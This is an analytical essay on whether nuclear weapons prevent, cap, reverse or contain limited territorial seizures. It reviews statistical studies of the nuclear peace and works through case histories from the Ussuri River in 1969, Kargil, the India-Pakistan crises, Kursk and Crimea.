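Earlier studies concluded that a norm against taking other states' territory made conquest much rarer after 1945 and almost ended it after 1975. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) disputes this, using a more comprehensive list of attempts. States now rarely try to conquer whole countries, but they have kept trying to take parts of them, far more often than scholars had recognized. Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to a notice from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center (*Dan Altman*, 2026).

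Before 1945, a state often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now it is more likely to seize a small area first and then try to avoid a war. Sometimes this fails. According to the Dickey Center's notice, Altman showed that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945.

Of the 36 island seizures that Altman counts since 1918 (28 without repeats), only the one in the Falklands led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend any of the victims. War followed about 3 percent of the 36 seizures, but that rate wouldn't apply to an island picked at random, because attackers choose islands they expect the owner to give up. Altman suggests, for example, that China might take positions in the Spratlys while severe weather has forced the occupants to leave.

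Many of these places seem to have little value. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) finds that the material or ethnic value of land mostly fails to explain why states seize it. The paper argues that people more often take territory "to be seen seizing it," and that the motive often comes from officers trying to advance their careers. If so, a nuclear threat aimed at a government may do little to deter such officers. The argument also suggests that deniable seizures differ from many of those in the data, since an operation that the government disowns brings less public credit, though it might still help an officer impress his superiors.

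These counts are weak evidence about the effect of nuclear weapons. Large conquests became rarer at the start of the nuclear age, but governments also signed the United Nations Charter in 1945, which forbids the use of force against another state's territory. Very few countries have nuclear weapons, so most small seizures probably involve no nuclear power. Attacks on a nuclear power are rare. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, which predates Ukraine's 2024 offensive into Russia's Kursk region, lists only four: the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the Falklands in 1982 and Kargil in 1999. In all four, the two sides fought over land whose ownership they disputed, or which one had taken from the other in an earlier war.

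### A factor of 2.7 million

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) tried to isolate the effect of nuclear weapons by comparing every pair of states, year by year. When both states had nuclear weapons, war was far less likely, but lower-level conflict, such as crises and limited uses of force, was more likely. He took this as support for the stability-instability paradox.

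Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller then reran the analysis with Rauchhaus's data and code for *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2013). They got the same results but report that a computational error had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Using methods they consider better, they find that nuclear pairs are not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight wars, and not significantly more or less likely to engage in low-level conflict.

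*Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence* (Steward 2017), by a mathematician at the US Air War College, reports the estimates for war as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that non-nuclear pairs of states are more prone to war than nuclear pairs, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchhaus | about 2.7 million | 893,000 to 8,531,000 |
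| Bell and Miller, not counting Kargil as a war | 1.6 | 0.09 to 30 |
| Bell and Miller, counting Kargil as a war | 0.47 | 0.08 to 3.0 |

The huge number comes from a problem that statisticians call separation. A simple version of this kind of model looks like this:

log odds of war = a + b × (1 if both states have nuclear weapons, 0 if not)

The software searches for the value of b that fits the data best. If no nuclear pair in the data ever fought a war, the fit keeps improving as b becomes more negative. There is no best value, so the software stops at some large negative number. A ratio of 2.7 million corresponds to a b of about −14.8, and software that stopped earlier or later would have produced a very different ratio. Bell and Miller used Firth logit, which penalizes extreme values of b and so gives a finite answer.

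The estimate is very uncertain, though. Without Kargil, the interval runs from nuclear pairs being eleven times as prone to war as other pairs to being one-thirtieth as prone. Counting Kargil as a war reverses whether the estimate shows nuclear pairs as more or less prone to war. It counts if it passed the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, and Steward says only about 100 deaths separate the two classifications.

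There is little data on nuclear pairs. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counts 44 of them between 1954 and 2010, with a combined 1,115 years of observation, compared with 513,622 years for the 13,813 non-nuclear pairs. About nineteen wars broke out between non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010. At that rate, nuclear pairs would have fought only about 0.04 wars (19 ÷ 513,622 × 1,115) even if their weapons made no difference. This calculation is crude because the periods don't quite match and some wars involved several pairs. But it shows that an absence of war between nuclear states proves little about deterrence, and that a single war is enough to make them look violent.

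### Old enemies

Low-level conflict is more common than war, so it should provide more evidence. On Bailo and Goldsmith's scale, on which the most violent year scored 7, nuclear pairs averaged 0.25 and non-nuclear pairs 0.01. This difference is weaker support for the paradox than it appears, because the conflict was concentrated in a few nuclear pairs. Twenty-five of the 44, including Britain and France, had none. Multiplying each pair's average by its years of observation suggests that five pairs account for about 86 percent of the nuclear pairs' total, and India and Pakistan alone for more than a quarter.

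India and Pakistan were fighting over Kashmir long before either had nuclear weapons. A study that leaves out this history may treat the weapons as the cause of a rivalry that helped to produce them. When Bell and Miller adjusted for how much each pair of states had fought before going nuclear, they no longer found a statistically significant increase in low-level conflict. That adjustment is the main reason they and Rauchhaus disagree about small clashes, while their disagreement about war comes from statistical separation. The lack of a significant increase doesn't show that nuclear weapons have no effect. Bell and Miller's result undermines the claim that the weapons cause more small clashes, but it doesn't support the claim that they prevent them.

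Bailo and Goldsmith think a more basic problem with both studies is that they include thousands of irrelevant pairs of countries, which make the non-nuclear world look more peaceful than a realistic comparison would. Botswana and Costa Rica have nothing to fight over and are unlikely ever to build nuclear weapons, but they count for as much as India and Pakistan.

Bailo and Goldsmith instead use a method called synthetic control, which they applied to India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For India and Pakistan, the method combines other pairs of states into a weighted average that resembles the two countries' earlier record of conflict. The estimated effect of nuclear weapons is the difference in conflict between the real pair and this artificial one after both countries acquired the weapons. Only one of the three pairs fought more than its artificial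 counterpart in the way the paradox predicts.

Kroenig and Trager avoid irrelevant pairs differently, by comparing nuclear-armed states only with each other. Their finding that conventional conflict is more common in more stable nuclear relationships is therefore less open to this criticism. But it still depends on a small group of countries, and the same few rivalries could explain it.

### Fighting a nuclear power without nuclear weapons

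Many more conflicts involve only one nuclear power. From 1945 to 2010, nuclear and non-nuclear states fought each other in sixteen wars, almost as many as the nineteen between non-nuclear states. There were far fewer pairs of this mixed kind, so the rate of war per pair was about eight times as high. (War on the Rocks' list has only four attacks because it leaves out wars in which the nuclear power was fighting abroad, as the United States was in Korea.)

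The political scientist Paul Avey has studied why non-nuclear states risk confronting nuclear-armed ones. He finds that they often consider their opponent's nuclear weapons but judge that using them would do the opponent more harm than good. A nuclear strike might destroy what is in dispute, harm friendly or neutral countries, bring new enemies into the war or encourage other states to build their own weapons. These drawbacks matter less to a nuclear power that faces disaster, so a non-nuclear state tries to work out what would provoke a nuclear strike and to avoid threatening its opponent's survival.

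This implies that a non-nuclear state with a strong army should be more cautious than one with a weak army, because it poses a greater danger and so gives a nuclear opponent more reason to use its weapons. Wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states should therefore mostly involve non-nuclear states that are much weaker than their opponents, and Avey finds that they do.

*Counting Wars in Nuclear Monopoly*, an appendix to Avey's book on these conflicts, gives some evidence against another possible reason strong non-nuclear states fight less, that they get what they want without a war. If that were the reason, the non-nuclear states that won disputes should have been stronger than those that lost, but the typical winner was weaker. It had an eight-to-one disadvantage in military spending per soldier, compared with four to one for the typical loser. Avey urges caution because the numbers are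 small and victory is hard to code.

Britain's nuclear arsenal didn't prevent Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands in April 1982, which fits his account. The islands were thousands of miles from Britain, whose survival was never in question. A nuclear strike on them would have killed the people Britain wanted to free, and a strike on the Argentine mainland would have outraged most of the world. Britain also had a navy capable of retaking the islands, and its conventional forces did so in June. This doesn't prove that Argentina's leaders reasoned this way, and they may simply have expected Britain not to fight.

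Nuclear powers also start disputes with non-nuclear states. Bell and Miller find more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one side has nuclear weapons. They think the evidence fits the explanation that states take on wider interests after acquiring nuclear weapons and so get into disputes with countries they had never fought before. They find this more convincing than the idea that a nuclear arsenal protects a state well enough for it to attack stronger neighbors it would once have feared. If they are right, Kapur's account may fit Pakistan, but it isn't the general pattern.

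Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, disputes even this finding, objecting that Bell and Miller include every pair of states and pool all the observations in one regression. Pooling mixes comparisons between different pairs with comparisons of the same pair before and after one state gets nuclear weapons. Because nuclear powers differ from other states in many ways, only the before-and-after comparison gives much evidence about the weapons' effect. With methods that account for such differences, the emboldening effect becomes much less reliable.

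### Proxies and secret pilots

The results of these studies also depend on what researchers count as a conflict between two states. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American airmen. The standard list of wars, from the Correlates of War project, does not list the Soviet Union as a participant, so Avey counts Korea as a war between nuclear and non-nuclear states. He notes that a rival list by Dan Reiter, Allan Stam and Michael Horowitz does include the Soviet Union, which makes Korea a major war between the two nuclear powers of the early 1950s. This is a large disagreement, because Kargil alone can reverse a result in these studies.

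Proxy wars are harder still to classify. If a nuclear power arms the rebels who take a bridge, a dataset might record a civil war, a dispute between two states or nothing. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier studies reached mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflicts. Using a new measure that includes these conflicts, they find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely than other pairs to fight indirectly.

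This is the best recent statistical evidence that nuclear rivals compete in ways other than fighting each other directly, and those methods are much closer to the case of the thirty unmarked men than a conventional war is. States may turn to proxies because nuclear weapons make direct fighting too dangerous. But the United States and the Soviet Union had interests on nearly every continent, and they would probably have armed each other's enemies even without nuclear weapons.

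Some denied attacks are missing from the datasets. A list of disputes has to name both states, so it leaves out a cut undersea cable if nobody knows who cut it. A government may also keep an incident out of the record by treating the attackers as bandits. If Carson is right that fear of escalation leads governments to keep quiet, nuclear rivals should hide more of their clashes than other states do. Suppose that nuclear and non-nuclear rivals each have 100 clashes, but researchers find only 50 of those between nuclear rivals and 90 of the others. Nuclear weapons would then seem to prevent almost half of all clashes even though they prevented none.

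### Prevent, cap, reverse or contain?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Steward counts three crises in that period in which nuclear war was a credible possibility: Cuba in 1962, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and Kargil. If each had carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, the chance of all three ending without one would still have been 73 percent (0.9³). The record is therefore consistent with strong containment, but it is too short to rule out a risk as high as 10 percent per crisis.

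Some evidence suggests that nuclear weapons limit how far states go. Steward reports that during the Cold War, disputes started by nuclear powers were more likely than those started by other states to end with a show of force rather than the use of force. The nuclear powers' disputes also escalated to war only a third as often as they had before those countries acquired the weapons. However, those countries had also changed in other ways, and the worldwide decline in large conquests suggests that nuclear weapons are not the only thing limiting what states try to take.

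There is little evidence that nuclear weapons help reverse a seizure. In Avey's data on disputes between nuclear and non-nuclear states, about 90 percent ended in a draw. Among disputes that stopped short of war, the nuclear state won 41 and the non-nuclear state won 20. A draw does not help a defender that has already lost territory. Higgins et al. find in *Survivability Not Superiority* that states with a secure second-strike capability tend to win nuclear crises, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

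Prevention has the least support of the four. The most favorable result is Suh's finding that other states are less likely to target a nuclear-armed state in a military dispute. But such disputes include threats and shows of force, so fewer disputes do not necessarily mean fewer territorial seizures. Deniable seizures are also among the incidents his data are most likely to miss.

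## What happened when nuclear-armed states were tested directly?

Historians know a good deal about a few cases in which someone attacked a nuclear-armed state's soldiers or took land it held. In each case, historians can examine what the attacker denied, how the two governments used their nuclear weapons as signals, and who held the ground afterwards.

The signals are easy to exaggerate, because leaders hint at nuclear use far more often than they threaten it. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, separates four kinds:

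- **Allusion:** words that remind others of the weapons without threatening to use them soon.
- **Gesture:** a move with nuclear forces that the other side is meant to notice.
- **Preparation:** a real step toward using the weapons.
- **Expressed threat:** an official statement, backed by gestures or preparations, that nuclear use may be imminent unless the other side complies.

### The Ussuri River, 1969

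On March 2, 1969, Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. A second battle followed on March 15. Perkovich calls these the first armed clashes directly involving nuclear-weapon states, though Soviet and American airmen had already fought in secret over Korea. Both governments openly acknowledged that their soldiers had fought, but each said the other had started it.

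The Soviet Union put its missile forces in the Far East on higher alert for several days. In September, a Soviet writer with known KGB connections wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet missiles were aimed at Chinese nuclear sites and that the world would learn of a strike only afterwards. He added that Moscow showed no noticeable preparations for war. Michael Gerson, whose history of the conflict Perkovich quotes, found no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear strike and concluded that they wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

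The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport on September 11, and talks on separating the two armies followed. Chinese leaders feared the Soviet offer was cover for a surprise invasion.

The Soviet arsenal was much larger than China's, but it did not prevent the ambush. Soviet threats helped bring about talks but didn't win back the island, which a 1991 border agreement left with China. The conflict was contained, but nobody can say whether nuclear weapons limited the attack, because China may never have wanted to do more than make a point on one island.

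### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In early 1999, Pakistani soldiers began moving into empty outposts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. By May they were 8 to 12 kilometers inside Indian-held territory, according to *Threading the Needle*. Their positions, at 14,000 to 16,000 feet, overlooked the road to Leh, the supply route for Indian troops on the Siachen Glacier, which India had occupied in 1984. Pakistan seems to have counted on India failing to retake the posts and being reluctant to widen the war, and on foreign governments then stepping in to stop the fighting.

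Pakistan said the intruders were Kashmiri militants, but evidence soon contradicted this claim, as Sood (2026) shows in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*. On May 24, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, told his Indian counterpart, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, that the army was not involved. Two days later, Indian intelligence intercepted a call between Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and his chief of staff that showed the army had planned and carried out the operation. Indian soldiers also found at least one Pakistani soldier among the dead. In June, India passed transcripts of the intercepted calls to Sharif through private intermediaries and shared them with other governments.

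Pakistan kept denying its role anyway. On July 11, after it had agreed to withdraw, its foreign minister said the militants had responded to an appeal to de-escalate. The next month, Pakistan gave gallantry awards to nearly a hundred soldiers, most of them dead. Good evidence helped India persuade other governments that Pakistan was responsible, but it did not make Pakistan admit it.

The nuclear signals were vague. Pakistan's foreign secretary said on May 30 that his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory, but a spokesman said two days later that the remark did not refer to nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, then on the US National Security Council staff, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan readying its nuclear weapons. Musharraf and India both denied moving any. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, thinks the public remarks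 were for domestic audiences. BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* reports a similar view from Pakistani analysts, who say there was no reason for even an implicit threat because Pakistan knew the Indian Air Force would not cross the Line of Control.

India fought uphill on its own side of the line. Its ministers at first hesitated to use aircraft for fear of escalation, then approved their use on May 25 on condition that they not cross into Pakistani-held territory. The first assault on Tololing, the key ridge, failed on May 22 and 23, but Indian troops had taken it by June 20, and on July 4 they captured Tiger Hill, another important height. By then China had publicly advised a return to pre-conflict positions, and the US Congress was considering a resolution to suspend international loans to Pakistan. Sharif flew to Washington for help, but President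 Clinton told him to withdraw. On July 4 Pakistan announced that it would, and the last intruders were gone by July 26.

Nuclear deterrence did not prevent the seizure at Kargil. Conventional assaults and diplomatic pressure reversed it. The war stayed contained, and the best-known argument about Kargil is over whether nuclear weapons limited it.

### Did nuclear weapons cause Kargil or limit it?

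The political scientists Sumit Ganguly and S. Paul Kapur published both sides of this argument in a joint book, *India, Pakistan, and the Bomb* (2010). Kapur holds that nuclear weapons encouraged the incursion by shielding Pakistan from full-scale retaliation. He doubts that the same weapons restrained India. In his view, India stayed behind the Line of Control because it wanted international support and believed it could win without crossing.

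Ganguly thinks Pakistan had reasons to act that were unrelated to nuclear weapons, including its long-standing claim to Kashmir and its anger over Siachen. He thinks the weapons mainly affected India's response. When Pakistan sent infiltrators into Kashmir in 1965, India attacked across the international border toward Lahore. In 1999 India did not cross that border, which Ganguly attributes to Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

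Kapur and Ganguly could both be right about what nuclear weapons did, since Kapur mainly explains why the war began and Ganguly why it stayed small. If Pakistan's generals expected the nuclear danger to restrain India, and it did, the weapons both encouraged the incursion and limited the war. Their disagreement is about what would have happened without the weapons.

The evidence that nuclear weapons caused the incursion is suggestive but thin. The timing fits, and Sood agrees with Kapur that Pakistan treated its weapons as "strategic immunity" for changing territorial boundaries. But Pakistan had also sent fighters into Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, before either country had nuclear weapons, and the road to Leh was a tempting target as long as Indian troops were on Siachen.

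It is also hard to prove that nuclear weapons restrained India, because India was able to win without crossing the Line of Control. V. P. Malik, who commanded the Indian Army, said that India came closest to enlarging the conflict in late May, when its attacks were failing. That suggests its restraint depended partly on success. If India had failed to take Tololing, it would have had to choose between losing the heights and widening the war, and its choice would have shown much more about the effect of nuclear weapons.

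*Threading the Needle* concludes that India won because it met two conditions. It had a conventional option that could succeed within the limits it had set, and it could retaliate strongly enough to make Pakistani escalation irrational. Analysts estimate that each side had about eight warheads. The article finds 13 attempts by one nuclear power to coerce another by threatening a limited conventional victory. Five succeeded, and in all five the coercing state met both conditions. But a workable conventional option is easier to recognize in hindsight, and it was not obvious that India had one on May 23, after the first assault on Tololing had been beaten back.

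Pakistan also showed restraint. Its men were losing the heights, but it did not send the large reinforcements that might have held them. Fear of a wider war could explain this, and Sharif reportedly feared one, but so could the need to keep denying Pakistan's involvement.

### Substrategic paralysis

India did less in the next two crises. After gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001, it mobilized nearly 800,000 troops (Yusuf and Zeb 2026, in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*). India's reserve formations took more than a month to reach the border, while Pakistan's had a shorter distance to travel, and India lost the chance for a quick raid. Brajesh Mishra, Vajpayee's national security adviser, later said he had been fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten nuclear use if India crossed the border, though he doubted that it would carry out the threat. In November 2008, ten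 men from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, killed 174 people in Mumbai, but India did not strike back.

The article *Escaping Paralysis* calls this condition "substrategic paralysis," in which a nuclear-armed state avoids even low-level fighting with a nuclear rival because it fears a limited nuclear strike. Suppose India sends tanks into Pakistan and Pakistan fires one short-range nuclear weapon at them. India's official policy is massive retaliation, but Pakistan could then destroy Indian cities. Since India might not dare to carry out its policy, Pakistan can plausibly threaten the small strike, which gives India a reason not to send the tanks. This paralysis seems to be the effect of Kapur's mechanism on the stronger state.

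The article describes four ways in which a state can try to escape:

- **Punish:** threaten to destroy the rival's cities after any nuclear use, however small.
- **Move quickly with conventional forces:** make a limited attack that leaves the rival to choose between backing down and escalating.
- **Disarm:** build forces accurate enough to destroy most of the rival's nuclear weapons.
- **Match:** develop an answer at every level, including small nuclear strikes.

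After 2002, Indian strategists discussed punishing Pakistan through a plan called Cold Start, under which brigades would make shallow attacks before Pakistan or foreign diplomats could react. According to Sood, the Indian government clarified that it had not adopted the plan, but Pakistan used it to justify a nuclear missile with a range of 70 kilometers. The plan's basic weakness, as *Escaping Paralysis* acknowledges, is that an attack painful enough to make Pakistan back down might also provoke the nuclear strike that India wants to avoid. The article points to signs that India has since moved from punishment toward being able to destroy Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, though attempting this could be disastrous if even a few missiles survived.

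Paralysis is hard to identify, because a state that does nothing may simply lack a good option. Sood heard both explanations for India's inaction in 2008 from people who were in Delhi at the time. Some said that Pakistan's willingness to use nuclear weapons first had deterred India. Others said that India could not hit the group's leaders without killing bystanders and expected American pressure to achieve more. Kargil is a poor example of paralysis, since India fought hard there for two months.

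### India and Pakistan in 2016, 2019 and 2025

India struck back after each of the next three attacks that led to a major crisis, and it struck harder each time. Pakistan denied sponsoring any of the attacks.

On September 18, 2016, four militants killed 19 soldiers at an Indian army camp at Uri, in Kashmir. Ten days later, five Indian teams crossed the Line of Control at night, attacked what India called launch pads for militants and returned before dawn. India announced the raids and said they were over. Pakistan denied that they had happened, took foreign diplomats to the area to support its account, and blamed artillery fire for the deaths of two of its soldiers that night.

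Here Pakistan, the target, was the one that denied the attack, which resembles the tacit cooperation that Carson found in Korea. Sood agrees with Yusuf and Zeb that the denial spared Pakistan's leaders domestic pressure to retaliate. Neither side sent nuclear signals. But Yusuf and Zeb add that Pakistan's silence may have convinced India that it could do more next time.

In February 2019, a suicide bomber from Indian-held Kashmir killed more than 40 paramilitary police at Pulwama. Jaish-e-Mohammed, another group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. India bombed what it said was the group's training camp at Balakot, well outside the disputed territory. Pakistan said the bombs had hit a hillside, but this time it could not deny that Indian aircraft had come. The next day Pakistani aircraft attacked across the Line of Control, deliberately aiming about 500 yards away from military targets,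 according to Yusuf and Zeb. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot.

Pakistan also publicized a meeting of its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons. Officials on each side told Washington that the other side was preparing its nuclear forces. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, later wrote that American diplomats had needed several hours to convince each side otherwise. The BBC reports that Ajay Bisaria, India's envoy to Pakistan at the time, thinks Pompeo overstated the danger and his own role. Pakistan returned the pilot within days, and the crisis ended.

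On April 22, 2025, gunmen attacked tourists near Pahalgam in Kashmir, killing 26 civilians. A little-known group claimed responsibility and then withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan, which called for an international investigation and suggested that India had staged the attack. On May 7, India hit nine sites that it linked to militants, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. Pakistan retaliated, and by May 10 both countries were striking each other's air bases.

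The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* concludes that India probably lost several aircraft on the first day but finds no evidence that any manned aircraft crossed into the other side's airspace. India relied on missiles and drones and sent no ground troops. A ceasefire took effect on the afternoon of May 10, after a burst of American phone calls.

By the four standards, the three crises look much alike. India's arsenal did not prevent the militant attacks, although Pakistan's responsibility for each remains disputed, and Pakistan's arsenal did not prevent the Indian strikes. No land changed hands, so there was nothing to reverse, and all three crises were contained. Nuclear danger probably limited India's response, since India has the stronger army but sent only raiding parties, aircraft and missiles. But India has gone further over time, from a night raid near the Line of Control to strikes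 on air bases across Pakistan. Prime Minister Narendra Modi has since said that India will no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them.

### Was a nuclear war averted in May 2025?

President Trump said that his administration had stopped what "could have been a bad nuclear war." Perkovich contrasts this claim with studies by Sood and by Yusuf and Zeb, which by his summary found that neither side made a nuclear threat or thought the other had. Sood found only one possible signal, a report that Pakistan had called a meeting of its National Command Authority, but the defense minister said no meeting had taken place. Yusuf and Zeb also mention that Pakistan pointedly reminded the world of the nuclear setting, which is an allusion in Perkovich's terms.

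The agreement between the two studies is impressive because a former Indian diplomat wrote one and the lead writer of the other, Moeed Yusuf, was Pakistan's national security adviser. Still, both governments had reasons to play down the danger. India doesn't want to admit that Pakistan's weapons restrain it or that it needed an American mediator, and Pakistan wants to look like a responsible nuclear power.

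The finding is strong evidence that neither government was about to launch a nuclear attack, but it is less informative about accidents. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* points out that India hit Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear command. A Pakistani officer could have mistaken that strike for the start of an attempt to disarm the country, even though nobody had made a threat. The risk may therefore have risen in the last two days of fighting, but there is no evidence that Washington stopped a nuclear war that was about to start.

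### Kursk, 2024

Deniability can't explain why Russia's nuclear weapons did not prevent Ukraine's incursion into the Kursk region. Regular Ukrainian troops crossed the border in force on August 6, 2024, and Kyiv openly acknowledged the operation after saying little for a few days. Within a month, Ukraine claimed to hold about 500 square miles. That is a large area for a border raid but a tiny share of Russia, and the incursion did not endanger the Russian state.

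Russia had issued nuclear warnings throughout the war. In September 2022, President Vladimir Putin promised to use "all weapon systems available to us" against a threat to Russia's territorial integrity, and said he was not bluffing. Taken literally, that promise covered Ukraine's invasion of Kursk. In November 2024 he approved a new doctrine with looser conditions for nuclear use, although Ukraine's use of Western missiles was a more obvious reason than the invasion. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine invaded, as 19FortyFive notes. It retook nearly all the land by the following spring, using conventional forces and North Korean troops.

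Perkovich's account of 2022 helps explain why the warning did not protect Kursk. He judges that Russia made only one serious nuclear threat between the invasion and the end of 2024, although Voice of America counted 135 threats. The serious one came in the autumn of 2022, when Russian forces were being routed. American intelligence then put the chance of nuclear use as high as 50 percent if the Russian lines collapsed and Crimea was in danger. Losing some border villages two years later was humiliating for Russia, but much less dangerous than a collapse that put Crimea at risk. This fits Avey's finding that non-nuclear states look for actions that would not drive a nuclear opponent to desperation.

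So a nuclear arsenal can fail to prevent a limited incursion even when the attacker admits to it. But Kursk is an unusual test because Russia had already invaded Ukraine and was bombing its cities, so Ukraine had much less to lose by crossing the border than a country at peace would have. In Sood's view, Russia's nuclear warnings did not deter Ukraine because Ukraine felt its existence was at stake.

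### The strategic ceiling

Park (2026) argues in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling* that nuclear weapons encouraged the wars of 2025. He examines the May fighting between India and Pakistan, Israel's attack on Iran in June and the continuing war in Ukraine. In each, he says, nuclear weapons created a "strategic ceiling," a level of violence that everyone expected the war to stay below. Leaders who trust this limit can fight below it for prestige, regional dominance or votes at home.

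Much of this is the stability-instability paradox, but Park adds Mark Bell's idea that nuclear weapons make states more willing to attack others and to ignore their allies' advice. He also extends the paradox to wars in which one side has no nuclear weapons. Iran and Ukraine had none, but Park argues that the nuclear balance between the United States and Russia kept outside powers from joining in, which allowed a long conventional war.

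Nuclear weapons alone can't explain why India attacked in 2025 but not in 2001 or 2008, because both India and Pakistan had them in all three years. By 2025, India had better precision weapons, Modi had made promises to voters, and the United States had become more tolerant. Park discusses the precision weapons and the domestic politics, but he treats them as additions to the nuclear explanation when they may explain most of the change. He also leaves out any wars that nuclear weapons prevented.

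Park's account of India and Pakistan also attributes conflicting beliefs to their leaders. They felt free to fight because they were certain the war would stay limited, but they quickly accepted mediation because of "nuclear anxiety." Park says that without the nuclear danger, India might have been tempted to press on for a decisive victory. If so, the weapons made the war shorter and smaller, whether or not they helped start it. His thesis is most convincing for Russia, whose arsenal gave NATO a strong reason not to send its own forces into Ukraine.

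### What varies with the outcome

| Case | What was denied | Nuclear signals | Prevent | Cap | Reverse | Contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ussuri River, 1969 | Starting the fight | Soviet alert and hints of a strike | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Kargil, 1999 | That the intruders were soldiers | Pakistani allusions; disputed reports of preparations | No | Probably, for India's response | Yes | Yes |
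| Uri, 2016 | Sponsorship, and then India's raid | None | No | Probably | No land taken | Yes |
| Balakot, 2019 | Sponsorship | Command meeting; claims of missile movements | No | Probably | No land taken | Yes |
| May 2025 | Sponsorship | Reported command meeting, which Pakistan denied | No | Probably, at a higher level | No land taken | Yes |
| Kursk, 2024–25 | Nothing | Earlier warnings; new doctrine | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

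The table lists only attacks that took place, so prevention failed in every row. The fighting also stayed non-nuclear in every case, so the cases can't show which precautions kept it from becoming nuclear.

Some defenders recovered their land and others did not, but the outcomes did not match the strength of their nuclear signals. The Soviet Union made the most frightening nuclear hints and did not recover its island. India made almost no nuclear signals in 1999 and recovered its mountains. Russia had been warning of nuclear war for two years, but it needed infantry and artillery to clear Kursk. India and Russia could both retake the land with conventional forces, regarded it as their own, and were willing to accept heavy losses. Conventional strength alone was not enough, since the Soviet Union had plenty in 1969 and chose to press for talks.

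India's fight at Kargil was also slow. In Schram's model a short fight is safer, but India's leaders accepted two months of uphill assaults because a faster campaign might have meant crossing the Line of Control.

Denial seems to have affected how far the India-Pakistan crises escalated. In 2016 Pakistan denied that India had struck, and it did not retaliate. In 2019 and 2025 it acknowledged the strikes and retaliated. The later strikes were also larger and harder to hide, so Pakistan may have been able to deny the 2016 raid only because it was small.

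## Does a nuclear umbrella cover small attacks on allies?

India and Russia accepted heavy losses to retake land they regarded as their own, in Kargil and Kursk. A government that extends a nuclear umbrella promises to take similar risks for another country's land. During the Cold War, French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would trade New York for Paris. It is even harder to believe that a president would risk losing New York to defend a bridge in Estonia.

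Under the illustrative numbers for Schram's model, an ally can leave its own bridge undefended. With nuclear risk and evenly matched forces, a government fights only for a stake of at least 5.5. Suppose the bridge is worth 6 to the ally and 2 to its nuclear-armed protector. The ally would fight if the forces were evenly matched. But if it has only a 10 percent chance of winning alone, it fights only for a stake of at least 9.9, so it gives up the bridge. The protector could even the odds, but it won't fight for a stake of 2.

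But the protector may have more at stake than the bridge. If Washington ignored a seizure in Estonia, the rest of NATO's 32 members would have reason to doubt its promise to them. That risk could raise the protector's stake well above 2. It could also give the protector a reason to accept the attacker's denial, because a government that says no attack took place hasn't openly broken its promise.

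### What Article 5 requires

Under Article 5 of the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all of them. Each member must then assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary," which may include armed force. A member could therefore send a division, or it could send ammunition and impose sanctions. The treaty doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so the umbrella depends on the policies of the nuclear-armed members, mainly the United States.

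The treaty also leaves open how small an armed attack can be and still fall under Article 5. NATO leaders have said since 2016 that a hybrid attack, which mixes military and non-military methods, could qualify, but that they would decide case by case. The alliance has invoked the article only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Article 4 requires only that members consult when one of them believes its territory, independence or security is under threat.

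Any NATO member can help another without a vote, but a joint NATO operation needs consensus. Suppose each of the victim's 31 allies has an independent 98 percent chance of accepting the evidence about who attacked. The chance that all 31 accept it is only about 53 percent (0.98³¹). Real governments persuade and pressure one another, so the true figure should be higher. Still, an attacker needs to create doubt in only a few allied governments. *Legal Deterrence by Denial* similarly argues that ambiguous methods can give opponents of escalation an argument even when the attacker is identified.

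### Crimea, without a guarantee

Ukraine had no such promise in 2014. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, but none of them promised to fight for it.

On February 27, 2014, armed men without insignia took over the Crimean parliament. Others surrounded Ukrainian bases over the following days. On March 4, Putin said that they were local self-defense forces and that anyone could buy such uniforms in a shop. Russia annexed Crimea on March 18. On April 17, Putin acknowledged that Russian soldiers had backed the self-defense forces. By then Russia held the whole peninsula, so the admission did him little harm.

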